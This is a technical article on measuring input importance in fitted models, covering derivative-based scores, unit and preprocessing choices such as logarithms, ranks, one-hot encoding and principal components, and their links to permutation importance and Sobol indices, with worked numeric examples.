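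In a single-index model, the output is a function F of a weighted sum of the inputs, called the index, so each input's mean signed derivative is its coefficient times the average slope of F. Stoker (1984), in *Consistent Estimation of Scaled Coefficients*, used this to estimate the coefficients up to that common factor, which must not be zero. If F squares the index and the index is symmetric around zero, every mean signed derivative is 0 and the ratios between coefficients can't be recovered from them. The mean absolute derivative equals the absolute coefficient times the average absolute slope of F, so it still ranks inputs by the size of their coefficients whenever F isn't flat, but it doesn't show their signs.

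Stoker also proved that the mean signed derivative equals the covariance between the outcome and a function that depends only on how the inputs are distributed, so it can be obtained without computing any slopes. This holds because shifting every data point slightly to the right changes the average outcome in proportion to the average slope, and the same shift can be described as a change in how common each input value is. For a single standard normal input, the function is x itself, so the mean signed derivative equals the ordinary regression slope even when the true relationship is curved. For example, if the outcome is x³, the slope 3x² averages 3, and the least-squares line also has a slope of 3.

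This equality requires normally distributed inputs. Suppose the outcome is x² and x follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a long right tail. The average slope is 2, but the least-squares line has a slope of 4 because the few large values pull it up. Real inputs can be much more skewed. An exponential distribution has a skewness of 2, while *Deep Partial Least Squares for Empirical Asset Pricing* (Dixon, Polson and Goicoechea, 2022) reports a skewness of 7.76 for the cash-flow volatility of companies in the Russell 1000 stock index in February 2013.

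In *Semiparametric Estimation of Index Coefficients*, Powell, Stock and Stoker (1989) averaged the slopes with more weight where data are denser. The weighted average stays proportional to the coefficients, and computing it doesn't require dividing by the estimated density, a division that is unreliable where data are sparse. Their estimator amounts to a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of data points, with little weight on pairs that are far apart. They proved that its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, although slope estimates at single points improve more slowly.

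The mean absolute derivative doesn't fully share this advantage, because noise that cancels in a signed average adds up when absolute values are averaged. If the true slope is zero everywhere and a fitted model has a slope of 1 at half the points and −1 at the other half, the mean signed derivative is 0 but the mean absolute derivative is 1.

The econometricians also wanted the slopes of the true relationship, whereas the derivative score describes the fitted model. Their interpretation of average slopes as coefficients requires a single index. Stoker showed that with two indices, each has its own factor, so average slopes give the ratios of coefficients within an index but not between indices. An analyst can use the table of slopes to check whether a fitted model has a single index, because the ratio between any two columns should then be the same in every row. The small ReLU network fails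 this check because its slopes are 4 and −5 at one point and 6 and −3 at another, so no set of coefficients can summarise it.

### Choosing the unit

The standard deviation is only one possible yardstick. Grace and Bollen (2005), in *Interpreting the Results from Multiple Regression and Structural Equation Models*, discuss the alternatives using data from 90 sites in Southern California that had burned in wildfires. They altered some of the correlations for teaching purposes. A linear model predicts how much of the ground plants covered after the fire, in percentage points, from the severity of the fire, the elevation of the site and the age of the shrubs that burned. Severity is the diameter in millimetres of the thinnest twigs left. Besides standard deviations, Grace and Bollen propose a "relevant range" for each input, chosen by the researcher. Here these are 7 mm, 1,165 metres and 60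 years. Multiplying the absolute coefficients by each yardstick gives:

| Input | Absolute coefficient | Times standard deviation | Times relevant range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire severity | 7.96 per mm | 13.1 | 55.7 |
| Elevation | 0.038 per metre | 9.8 | 44.3 |
| Shrub age | 0.149 per year | 1.9 | 8.9 |

The raw coefficients rank shrub age above elevation only because a year is a larger step than a metre relative to the spread of each input. Scaling by either the standard deviation or the observed range puts elevation well ahead. The two scalings agree because the range is a similar multiple of the standard deviation for all three inputs.

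An input's full range depends on its two most extreme values, so one typing error can move the input to the top of the ranking. The full range also tends to grow as more data come in. The interquartile range ignores the extremes. Grace and Bollen's range requires judgement, and they acknowledge that it assumes the slope holds over the whole range.

Sometimes the purpose of the ranking determines which units to use. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, imagines a regression in which each apple eaten per week goes with 1.5 fewer visits to the doctor per year, and each orange with 0.25 fewer. Apples rank higher per piece of fruit. But if an apple costs 50 cents and an orange 5 cents, a dollar a week buys two apples, which go with 3 fewer visits, or 20 oranges, which go with 5 fewer, so oranges rank higher for someone on a budget. A landlord could similarly compare the cost of raising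 a ceiling by 10 centimetres with the 8 euros a month that this adds to the rent model's prediction.

In a curved model, multiplying an average slope by a large step doesn't give the effect of taking that step. For f = x² and x uniform between −3 and 3, the mean absolute derivative is 3 and the range is 6. Their product, 18, is the total change in the prediction as x crosses its range, counting both the fall of 9 and the rise of 9, even though the prediction is the same at both ends. For a large step, a better measure is the average absolute change in the prediction when that step is taken from each data point. Gelman suggests comparing predictions at one standard deviation below and above the mean of each input, but for f = x² and a standard normal x, both predictions are 1, so the difference is 0, while the spread-scaled score is 1.60.

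### Skewed and binary inputs

If all inputs are normal, scaling by the standard deviation or the interquartile range gives the same ranking, because the interquartile range is always about 1.35 standard deviations. The ranking can change when inputs are skewed. Suppose the logarithm of an input is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The input has a standard deviation of about 9.0 but an interquartile range of only 2.4. A normal input with the same interquartile range has a standard deviation of 1.8. If the model has the same slope in both inputs, scaling by the interquartile range gives them equal scores, while scaling by the standard deviation gives the skewed input a score five times as large. Most of that difference comes from a few data points in the tail, where the model is fitted to little data. I would be inclined to trust the larger score only after checking the slopes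 there.

Scaling by the interquartile range can fail for binary inputs. If 10% of flats have a lift, the 25th and 75th percentiles are both 0, so the score is 0 however much a lift adds to the predicted rent. The standard deviation of a binary input is the square root of p × (1 − p), where p is the share of ones. This is 0.5 for an even split, 0.3 for a 10% share and 0.1 for a 1% share.

People often scale numeric inputs but leave binary ones as 0 and 1, which makes the two kinds hard to compare. *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) gives an example using students' scores on an anxiety questionnaire. A difference of one standard deviation in age goes with a difference of 2 points in the score, and having counselling goes with a difference of 8 points. If the analyst scales only age, counselling looks four times as important. The counselling variable has a standard deviation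 of 0.5, so if the analyst scales both, counselling gets 4 points and looks twice as important.

Gelman recommends dividing numeric inputs by two standard deviations for this reason. A step from 0 to 1 in an evenly split binary input is two standard deviations, so this scaling gives numeric inputs a step of comparable size. In the example, age then gets 4 points against 8 for counselling. For a 90/10 split, two standard deviations are only 0.6, and Gelman accepts that the full step from 0 to 1 might overstate the importance of an input that is rarely 1. Whether to scale such an input by its spread depends on the purpose. A feature that adds 50 euros to the rent of 1% of flats has a spread-scaled score of 5 euros. That score is reasonable for describing the predictions as a whole, but it understates the effect on the tenants of those flats, who pay the full 50 euros.

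In a nonlinear model, the slope itself may misrepresent the effect of a binary input. Take f = 3x² − 2x³. Its slope is 6x − 6x², which is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, yet the prediction rises from 0 to 1 between them. The mean absolute derivative is therefore 0 even though the prediction depends on the input. The slope describes the effect of small changes from 0 or 1, which a binary input cannot make. The remedy is to predict each case twice, with the input set to 0 and then to 1, and average the absolute differences between the two predictions.

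### The dispute over standardised coefficients

Statisticians have argued about standardised coefficients for decades. According to Grace and Bollen, the geneticist Sewall Wright built path analysis on them in 1921, John Tukey criticised them in 1954, and Wright defended them in 1960 as a second way of interpreting the results. The main objection is that standardised coefficients confound the relationship between two variables with the variance of the sample, as the University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* puts it.

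King demonstrates this with three data points. The input values are 2, 4 and 4, and the outcomes are 5, 5 and 6. The regression slope is 0.25 and the standardised coefficient is 0.50. King then adds a fourth point, with an input of 20 and an outcome of 9.5. The slope stays at 0.25, but the standard deviation of the input rises from 1.16 to 8.39, and the standardised coefficient nearly doubles, to 0.98. The spread-scaled score increases sevenfold, from 0.29 to 2.10, because it isn't divided by the outcome's standard deviation, which also rises.

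King also argues that standardising adds no information. Dividing apples eaten and opinions of doctors by their standard deviations doesn't give them a common unit if they didn't already have one. King allows exceptions, such as psychological scales with no natural unit, but wants researchers to justify standardising each variable individually.

Another objection, which Gelman credits to Johan Bring, is that a coefficient describes what happens when the other inputs stay fixed, while the ordinary standard deviation includes variation that occurs only when the other inputs change too. Bring instead scales by the standard deviation left in an input once the others are known. Suppose the model with coefficients 3 and 0.1 had further inputs that accounted for 96% of x2's variance and none of x1's. The standard deviation left in x2 would be 20, its score would fall from 10 to 2, and x1 would rank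 first again. *Which variables have the biggest effect?* shows that Bring's measure ranks inputs in the same order as their t-statistics, the coefficients divided by their standard errors. That is odd for a measure of importance, since t-statistics normally measure how sure one can be that a coefficient isn't zero.

Gelman concedes most of these points but defends standardising as a default. In practice, the alternative is usually whatever unit the data file uses rather than a carefully chosen one, and readers compare the coefficients anyway.

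The objection about spread is weaker for ranking a fitted model's inputs than it is in King's setting. King's researchers want to know about a relationship, and the slope already describes it. Someone who asks which inputs account for the differences between a model's predictions in a given population needs to know how much the inputs vary there, so the score should include the spread. Including it can mislead people when they compare scores across populations. If floor area has a higher spread-scaled score in one city than in another, the model may be steeper there, or the flats may vary more in size. Using the same fixed step for both cities, such as 10 square metres, removes the ambiguity. Grace and Bollen recommend reporting the raw coefficients and the yardsticks alongside the standardised values, so that readers can undo the scaling.

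### Networks trained on standardised inputs

For most neural networks, the analyst standardises each input before training by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Software that differentiates the network with respect to these standardised inputs returns slopes per standard deviation. By the scaling rule, these are the slopes in the original units multiplied by the standard deviation, so their mean absolute value is already the spread-scaled score. For the model with coefficients 3 and 0.1, a network trained on standardised inputs would ideally learn 3 × z1 + 10 × z2, giving scores of 3 and 10.

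An analyst who doesn't notice this can multiply by the original standard deviations a second time, which turns the scores into 3 and 1,000. Rescaling every input to run from 0 to 1 instead gives slopes per full range, which are sensitive to extreme values. Standardising the outcome as well as the inputs divides the scores by the outcome's standard deviation, as with standardised coefficients. The input standard deviations normally come from the training data, so scores averaged over a new population still use the training population's spread.

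The discussion so far concerns one function written in different units, but scaling the inputs before training can produce a different function. This doesn't happen with ordinary least squares, because its coefficients adjust to cancel the scaling exactly, but it can happen with methods that penalise large coefficients. Ridge regression, for example, minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty weight times the sum of squared coefficients. Suppose there are 100 data points, two uncorrelated inputs with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 100, outcomes equal to 3 × x1 + 0.1 × x2, and a penalty weight of 100. In the original units, ridge regression halves the first coefficient to 1.5 and leaves the second at almost exactly 0.1, because such a small coefficient adds very little to the penalty. With standardised inputs, it halves both, which gives 1.5 and 0.05 in the original units.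 The spread-scaled scores are 1.5 and 10 for the first model and 1.5 and 5 for the second. Converting units can't reconcile these scores, because the two models make different predictions, and their permutation importances also differ.

Training by small steps has a similar effect even without a penalty. Suppose an analyst fits a linear model to the same data by gradient descent on half the mean squared error, starting with both coefficients at 0. Each step closes a fraction of the gap between a coefficient and its best value, and that fraction is the step size times the variance of the input. The variances are 1 and 10,000. The second coefficient diverges if the step size is above 0.0002, so the analyst might choose 0.0001. The second coefficient then reaches 0.1 in a single step, while the first is at only 0.29 after 1,000 steps. If training stops there, x1 gets a score of 0.29 instead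 of 3. With standardised inputs and a step size of 0.1, both coefficients are practically exact after 100 steps.

With enough training steps, a linear model would reach the same fit under either scaling. A neural network has many sets of weights that fit about equally well, and the scaling can affect which of them training finds, so training longer may not remove the difference. If two analysts trained on differently scaled inputs and their scores still disagree after converting the units, they should first compare the two models' predictions, both on the data and at nearby points.

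## Logs, ranks, encodings and other nonlinear preprocessing

Changing an input's units divides its slope by the same factor at every data point, and multiplying by the standard deviation cancels that factor. But analysts often also take the logarithm of incomes, replace values with ranks, turn a category into columns of zeros and ones, or compress many inputs into a few. After steps like these, the spread-scaled score can rank inputs differently for two models that make identical predictions.

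### Logarithms

If an analyst replaces x with z = t(x), where t is a smooth increasing function, and rewrites the fitted model to take z, the chain rule implies that the slope in z at each data point is the slope in x divided by t′(x). Converting metres to centimetres therefore divides every slope by 100. For the natural logarithm, t′(x) is 1/x, so the slope in log x is the slope in x multiplied by x. Switching from raw to log units therefore gives more weight in the average to data points with larger x.

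The model f = b × log(x), where b is positive and log(x) is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, gets different spread-scaled scores in log and raw units. In log units, the slope is b everywhere and the standard deviation is 1, so the score is b. In raw units, the slope is b/x, which averages 1.65 × b, and the standard deviation of x is 2.16, so the score is 3.56 × b. The raw score is larger because points with small x raise the average slope, while points with large x raise the standard deviation.

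How far the two scores differ depends on how skewed the input is. For b = 1:

| Standard deviation of log x | Score in log units | Score in raw units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.56 |
| 2 | 2 | 400 |

The choice hardly matters for an input that varies by about 10%, but it can determine the whole ranking when an input varies over several orders of magnitude. Scaling by the interquartile range reduces the difference between the scores but doesn't eliminate it. In the third row, the scores become 1.35 and 2.40.

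It might seem that an analyst who knows an input's distribution could convert one score into the other. That fails because the conversion factor also depends on the shape of the fitted model. Let f = log(x1) + x2, where both inputs independently have the distribution from the third row:

| Spread-scaled score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log units | 1 | 1.65 |
| Raw units | 3.56 | 2.16 |

The conversion factor is 3.56 for x1 but 1.31 for x2, and the ranking reverses, even though the inputs have the same distribution and the analyst transformed them the same way.

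Permutation importance does not have this problem, because shuffling x1 and then taking logarithms gives the same column, and so the same predictions, as shuffling log(x1). This holds for any one-to-one transformation of a single input. Prediction reliance is also unaffected. In mean square, it is 2 for x1 and 9.3 for x2 in either unit.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists an axiom called affine scale invariance, under which an input's score must not depend on its unit or zero point. A temperature, for example, must get the same score in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The spread-scaled score satisfies this axiom, but the axiom doesn't require the score to stay the same when an input is replaced by its logarithm.

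With x in log units, the slope doesn't depend on the currency unit, because converting x from thousands of euros to euros only adds a constant, 6.9, to log x. The slope is also simple to interpret, since raising x by 1% changes the prediction by about a hundredth of the slope. Scores that multiply the slope by the input's value do depend on the unit. For f = b × log(x) and an income of 2,000 euros, the product of the slope and log x is 0.69 × b if the file records thousands of euros and 7.60 × b if it records euros. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrates a similar problem for image networks.

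### Ranks

Another common way to deal with skewed inputs is to replace each value with its scaled rank, the share of data points at or below it. Scaled rank rises quickly where data are dense and slowly where they are sparse, so its slope at x is the density of the data there. The slope of the prediction with respect to scaled rank is therefore its slope with respect to x divided by the density at x.

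Averaging over the data weights each stretch of x by its density, which cancels the division by density. The score is then the integral of the absolute slope over the range of x. This is the total variation of f, the sum of all its rises and falls. For f = x² and x between −3 and 3, the score in rank units is 18, whether the data cover the range evenly or nearly all lie close to zero.

This result is exact for a model with one input, and for each input of a model that adds up a separate curve for each input. If inputs interact but are independent, the score is the total movement averaged over the values of the other inputs.

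Because the density cancels, a change in the prediction counts as much in a sparse tail as in the crowded middle. Suppose that x1 and x2 each have 98% of their data between 0 and 10 and 2% between 10 and 20, spread evenly within each range. The prediction rises steadily by 1 as x1 goes from 0 to 10, then stays flat. As x2 increases, the prediction stays flat up to 10, then rises steadily by 1.5 between 10 and 20.

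| Mean absolute derivative | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw units | 0.098 | 0.003 |
| Rank units | 1 | 1.5 |

x1 scores about 33 times as high as x2 in raw units, but x2 scores higher in rank units, even though the model's slope in x2 is zero for 98% of the data. Multiplying each score by its input's standard deviation can't restore the original order, because without ties every ranked input has the same standard deviation, about 0.29.

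The way an analyst draws the points can also introduce rank units. The elementary effects method moves one input at a time by a fixed step. For this method, *Elementary effects for models with dimensional inputs of arbitrary type and range* (Rutjens, Band and colleagues, 2023) recommends drawing values between 0 and 1 and converting them with the inverse of the input's cumulative distribution. A step on the 0-to-1 scale is then a step in rank. Dividing the change in the output by that step gives a slope in rank units, while dividing by the change in the input itself gives a slope in raw units.

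### A ranking of stock characteristics

Chen, Pelger and Zhu (2020), in *Deep Learning in Asset Pricing*, apply the mean absolute derivative to inputs in rank form. They train neural networks on monthly returns of US stocks from 1967 to 2016, with 46 characteristics of each company and 178 economic time series as inputs. Each month, they rank all stocks on each characteristic and convert the ranks into quantiles. The main model gives every stock a weight in a single portfolio, chosen so that a stock's exposure to this portfolio explains its average return. To score the characteristics, they take the absolute derivative of the weight with respect to each one, average it over the test data from 1992 to 2016, and divide by the total so that the scores add up to one.

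The top three characteristics are short-term reversal (based on recent returns), a measure of unexplained trading volume, and momentum (based on returns over a longer past period). Because the inputs are quantiles, this means roughly that a stock's weight moves more, in total, between the bottom and top of the month's ranking on these characteristics than on the others. This is approximate because the characteristics are correlated and the model contains interactions. The scores don't measure the effect of a one-point change in last month's return, and a ranking based on raw units could be different.

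The scores also depend on what the model outputs. The main model outputs a portfolio weight, so its scores don't directly rank characteristics by their effect on predicted returns. Its top 20 characteristics include some from all six groups. In a second network, which forecasts returns, the 14 highest-scoring characteristics are almost all measures of past returns or of trading frictions, such as how hard a stock is to trade. Both networks use the same rank form of the characteristics, so the transformation doesn't explain the difference.

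Ranking within each month also removes any change that affects all stocks alike. If every stock became twice as volatile, all the volatility ranks would stay the same. Chen, Pelger and Zhu restore some of this information by including the monthly median of each characteristic among the economic series, but an effect that works through the median doesn't count towards the characteristic's own score.

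They report that the portfolio weight depends almost linearly on most characteristics taken one at a time, but that the relationship is steeper at the extremes for short-term reversal and momentum. The rank transformation may account for part of this. A straight line in raw returns would look steeper at the ends of the rank scale, because raw returns are sparser in the tails. For example, if f = x and x is standard normal, the slope in rank units is 2.5 at the median and 9.7 at the 95th percentile.

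### Several columns from one input

Analysts often give a model several columns computed from the same input, such as x and x². Each column's partial derivative describes the effect of changing that column while the others stay fixed, which may be impossible. For example, if the model is f = 2x − x², with separate columns for x and x², the partial derivatives are 2 and −1 at every data point, so their mean absolute values are 2 and 1. The total derivative with respect to x, which accounts for x² changing along with x, is 2 − 2x. If x is uniform between 0 and 2, this derivative falls from 2 to −2 across the range, and its absolute value averages 1.

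Adding the two column scores would give 3, three times the correct value, because taking absolute values first prevents the two effects from cancelling. An analyst should instead multiply each column's slope by the rate at which the column changes with x, add the results at each data point, and only then take absolute values and average. For permutation importance, the analyst should shuffle x and recompute x² from it, because shuffling one column alone produces impossible pairs such as x = 0.2 with x² = 3.

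A column that combines two inputs contributes to the scores of both. Suppose a model predicts rent in euros as 100 + 8 × floor area + 2 × volume, where volume is floor area times ceiling height. For a flat of 50 square metres with 2.5-metre ceilings, the slope in floor area is 8 + 2 × 2.5 = 13 euros per square metre. The slope in ceiling height is 2 × 50 = 100 euros per metre, although ceiling height has no column of its own.

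Akazan and Mbingui's networks expand each input into several columns, each a short bump-shaped curve called a B-spline, and learn a coefficient for each column. Their derivative score correctly adds the slopes of all the curves before taking the absolute value. They also test a score that adds the absolute coefficients. B-splines sum to 1 across the input's range, so equal coefficients produce a flat line. An input with equal coefficients therefore has no effect on the prediction and a derivative score of 0, but its coefficient score still grows with the size of the coefficients.

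### Categories

Most models can't take a category such as a city district directly, so analysts use one-hot encoding, which creates one column per district containing 1 for flats in that district and 0 for all others. Software will return a slope for each of these columns, but the slopes aren't well defined. Suppose a model predicts rents of 900, 1,000 and 1,300 euros in districts A, B and C. Each of these formulas makes exactly those predictions:

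| Constant | Slope in A | Slope in B | Slope in C | Sum of absolute slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 3,200 |
| 900 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| 1,000 | −100 | 0 | 300 | 400 |

Every flat has a 1 in exactly one of the three columns, so adding the same amount to all three slopes and subtracting it from the constant leaves the predictions unchanged. Only the differences between the slopes affect the predictions, and those differences are the same in every row.

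Akazan and Mbingui score a category by adding up the spread-scaled scores of its one-hot columns. If each district has a third of the flats, every column has a standard deviation of 0.47, and the category scores for the three formulas are about 1,508, 236 and 189 euros.

Comparing predictions between categories avoids the problem. The analyst predicts each flat's rent once for every district, keeping its other inputs fixed. For each flat, the analyst can then take the standard deviation of these predictions, weighting each district by its share of the data, and average the result over all flats. In the example, this average is 170 euros for all three formulas. It is comparable to the spread-scaled score of a numeric input in a linear model, which is also the standard deviation of the predictions as that one input varies. Rutjens and colleagues likewise replace the slope with a full step from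 0 to 1 for yes-or-no inputs.

Adding up the scores of a category's columns does work for some other scores. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) do this with SHAP values in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. SHAP values divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. In a linear model, a column's SHAP value is its slope times the difference between the column's value and its mean. An amount added to all three slopes therefore cancels in the sum, and a flat in district C gets 233 euros under every formula. This works only if the SHAP values keep their signs until they are added. Hwang and colleagues warn that the separate values can mislead, for example when a diagnosis appears to depend both on "smoker = yes" being 0 and on "smoker = no" being 1.

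### Principal components

When there are many correlated inputs, analysts sometimes replace them with principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums of the inputs. A ranking of components is hard to interpret, but the chain rule converts slopes in the components into slopes in the original inputs, which can be ranked instead. At each data point, the slope in an input is the sum, over all components, of the slope in the component times the input's weight in it, called a loading.

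With two standardised inputs, the principal components are (x1 + x2)/√2 and (x1 − x2)/√2. Suppose the model has a slope of 3 in each. Its slope in x1 is (3 + 3)/√2 = 4.24, and its slope in x2 is (3 − 3)/√2 = 0. The model's output does not depend on x2, although the two components look equally important. Taking absolute values before adding would wrongly give both inputs a slope of 4.24.

Dixon and colleagues use this conversion for a network trained on partial least squares scores, which are also weighted sums of the inputs, but with weights chosen using the outcome. They multiply the network's slopes with respect to the scores by the loadings to rank the original company characteristics as well as the scores.

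Compression can make the converted scores more alike. If the analyst in the example keeps only the first component, with a slope of 3, both inputs get 2.12, and no model of that component could give them different slopes. Something similar may have happened to the economic series in the asset-pricing study, where a recurrent network compresses all 178 series into four hidden states before they affect the portfolio weights. Most of the series end up with very similar scores. Chen, Pelger and Zhu attribute this to common factors behind the series, since every series that reflects a general economic trend appears important if the weights depend on that trend.

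Permutation importance also changes when an analyst combines two inputs into components, because shuffling one component changes both inputs at once. Its invariance to one-to-one transformations therefore holds only when the analyst transforms each input separately.

### Transformed outcomes

Models of house prices often predict the logarithm of the price. The slope of the predicted log price is the approximate proportional change in the predicted price per unit of the input, so a slope of 0.04 means about 4%. The slope in euros is this slope times the predicted price at that data point, so averaging the slopes in euros gives expensive houses more weight.

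This can reverse a ranking. Suppose half of the houses have a predicted price of 100,000 euros and the other half 1,000,000 euros, with these slopes:

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope in log price, cheaper houses | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Slope in log price, expensive houses | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Mean absolute derivative, log price | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Mean absolute derivative, euros | 15,000 | 22,000 |

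Input A ranks first when the scores measure percentage changes in price, and input B ranks first when they measure changes in euros. The ranking can't reverse like this if the log price is linear in the inputs, because each input's slope is then the same for every house, and converting to euros multiplies all the scores by the average predicted price.

### Bucketing and merging in SHAP rankings

SHAP values, like derivative scores, depend on how an analyst encodes the data. Hwang and colleagues measured the effect of ordinary encoding choices using census records of 46,144 people in Virginia. They trained a model built from decision trees to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then grouped ages into buckets and trained a new model for each grouping. The buckets covered either equal ranges of age or equal numbers of people.

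With fewer buckets, age had a lower average SHAP value and ranked lower on average. For some individuals, its rank changed by as much as 20 places. Where age had been the most important feature, it often dropped by three to five places. The data have eight inputs, so a shift of 20 places is possible only because each one-hot column is ranked separately.

They also kept one race category separate and merged the rest. The average SHAP value of race fell in every version. When only White people remained separate, the average fell slightly, but race was the most important feature for far fewer people. When only Asian people remained separate, both measures fell clearly, but the average SHAP value of race was higher than before among the few people for whom it still ranked first.

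Bucketing discards information, unlike the logarithm, and each grouping here had its own newly trained model, whereas the two versions of f made identical predictions. A model that receives only "under 50" or "50 and over" may actually depend less on age, and if it does, a lower SHAP value is correct. These comparisons therefore show that encoding choices can change a published ranking considerably, but they don't separate changes in the model from changes in how SHAP explains it.

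Bucketing age makes the slope in years zero almost everywhere, because a small change in age within a bucket has no effect on the prediction. The slope in the bucket's number depends on how the analyst drew the boundaries. Equal-width buckets approximate the raw scale, while buckets with equal numbers of people approximate ranks. Comparing the predictions for different buckets is better, as with categories.

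### Choosing where to differentiate

The general rule is to differentiate with respect to the quantity whose change the ranking is meant to describe, and to express the result in the units that matter to its readers. Whatever columns the model receives, that quantity is raw floor area for the effect of an extra square metre, log income for the effect of a 1% change in income, and rank for the effect of a company's position relative to its competitors. A mortgage lender worried about losses in euros should convert a log-price model's output to euros, while an investor comparing percentage returns can leave it in logs. The inputs and output don't have to be scaled the same way. *Explaining deep neural network models for electricity price forecasting with XAI* uses normalised inputs but actual prices in order to measure absolute rather than relative importance.

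The simplest way to follow this rule is to treat preprocessing as part of the fitted model. The analyst moves the chosen quantity by a small step, reruns every later stage with its means, loadings and other settings fixed at their training values, and compares the final predictions. This includes the effect of every column that depends on the quantity. The method fails for ranks computed from a finite data set, because a very small step usually leaves the rank unchanged and gives a slope of zero. The analyst can instead replace the rank with a smooth estimate of the cumulative distribution, or take the slope with respect to the rank itself.

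If no single kind of change suits all the inputs, a ranking of slopes will partly reflect the choice of scale. When two reasonable scales give different rankings, it is best to report both. For measuring how much the predictions depend on an input as a whole, a score that one-to-one transformations leave unchanged, such as prediction reliance, is more suitable.

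## Comparison with permutation importance and explained variance

Permutation importance and the derivative score are related when the inputs are independent and the fitted model f is the true regression function, which returns the average outcome for every combination of inputs. Under squared error, permutation importance then equals twice the part of the predictions' variance that involves the input, and the mean squared derivative sets an upper limit on that part.

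### From lost accuracy to variance

Suppose each outcome is f(x) plus noise that averages zero and is independent of the inputs. Before the shuffle, the error at a data point is just the noise. After the shuffle, it is the noise plus the change in the prediction, and its square is

noise² + 2 × noise × change + change².

The middle term averages to zero because the noise is independent of the change. Subtracting the original mean squared error removes the noise² term. Permutation importance is therefore the mean squared change in the prediction, which is prediction reliance in squared units.

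Now hold the other inputs at their values for one data point. If the inputs are independent, the shuffled input's original value and its replacement are two independent draws from the same distribution, and so are the two predictions. The mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance. For example, if two tosses of a fair coin score 0 or 1, their squared difference averages 0.5, and the variance of one toss is 0.25. Averaging over all data points gives

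permutation importance = 2 × average variance of the prediction when only this input varies.

Kucherenko and Iooss call this link between squared differences and variance the Sobol'-Jansen formula. The three flats from the shuffling example nearly fit it. Their predicted rents are 780, 1,020 and 1,260 euros, with a variance of 38,400. Averaged over all six possible shuffles, including the one that leaves every flat in place, the mean squared error rises by 75,200, slightly less than twice the variance (76,800). The two figures differ because the model's errors on these flats are slightly correlated with its predictions.

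Under squared error, shuffling an input increases the loss twice as much as deleting it and refitting the model. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) points out that the increase from deletion equals the variance itself. The refitted model predicts the average given the remaining inputs. When the input is shuffled instead, the original model's predictions still vary with it, and this uninformative variation adds to the error.

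Dividing the variance that involves an input by the total variance of the predictions gives the input's total Sobol index. It includes the input's effect on its own and its interactions with other inputs. Take f = 3 × x1 + 2 × x2 + x1 × x2, with independent standard normal inputs. The three terms have variances of 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 14:

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance involving the input | 9 + 1 = 10 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
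| Total Sobol index | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Permutation importance | 20 | 10 |
| Mean squared derivative | 10 | 5 |
| Mean absolute derivative | 3.00 | 2.02 |

The two indices add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts towards both.

Researchers in machine learning and in sensitivity analysis worked with these quantities separately for years. Homma and Saltelli introduced total Sobol indices in 1996, and Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance for random forests in 2001. In *MDA for random forests* (2021), Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet credit Gregorutti with first connecting the two, in 2015.

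### From variance to slopes

A Poincaré inequality limits the variance of a function by the size of its slopes. A function with zero slope everywhere is constant and has no variance, and a function with small slopes can't move far over the range of the data. For many input distributions there is a number C such that

variance of g ≤ C × mean squared slope of g

for every smooth function g of that input. The smallest such number is the distribution's Poincaré constant. To apply the inequality to a model with several inputs, treat the prediction as a function of one input while the others stay fixed, then average both sides over the other inputs. The result is

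variance involving the input ≤ Poincaré constant × mean squared derivative.

This step and the Sobol'-Jansen formula hold for any smooth fitted model with independent inputs. Only the step from accuracy to predictions requires the model to be right.

| Distribution of the input | Poincaré constant | Constant divided by variance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal with standard deviation σ | σ² | 1 |
| Uniform over a width w | w² / π² | 1.22 |
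| Exponential with mean m | 4 × m² | 4 |

Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2017) show in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* that the Poincaré constant is never smaller than the input's variance, because g(x) = x has a slope of 1 and the same variance as the input. Multiplying the mean squared derivative by the input's variance can therefore give an upper bound that is too low, although the bound is valid for normal inputs.

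Some distributions have no Poincaré constant. Roustant and colleagues give the example of an input that is uniform on two separate intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. A function can be 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second, rising only in the gap between them. Its slope is zero at every data point, yet its variance is 0.25. Similarly, if a town has only small and large flats, a rent model could depend on floor area but have zero slope wherever there are data.

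General formulas for the constant can be loose. Lamboni and colleagues extended the inequality from uniform and normal inputs to a wide class of continuous distributions, using a formula that Kucherenko and Iooss reproduce. For a normal input, this formula gives 6.28 × σ², more than six times the best possible value.

### What a small or large derivative proves

A small mean squared derivative proves that the predictions hardly depend on the input, provided that the inputs are independent and the Poincaré constant is known. Suppose the predictions have a variance of 100, and an input that is uniform over a width of 10 has a mean squared derivative of 0.2. The constant is then 100 / π², or about 10.1, so the variance involving the input is at most 2.03, or about 2% of the total. If the model is the true regression function, the input's permutation importance is at most 4.1. Roustant and colleagues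 suggest treating an input as unimportant when the upper limit on its share of the variance is below, for example, 5%.

The average has to be accurate for this to work. In a test with four inputs, Kucherenko and Iooss found that upper limits estimated from fewer than 30 points could fall below the true Sobol index.

A large mean squared derivative does not show that an input is important, because the inequality gives only an upper bound on the variance. For f = x² and a standard normal x, the variance is 2 and the bound is 4. The gap can be much wider, for example if the prediction has shallow but rapid ripples.

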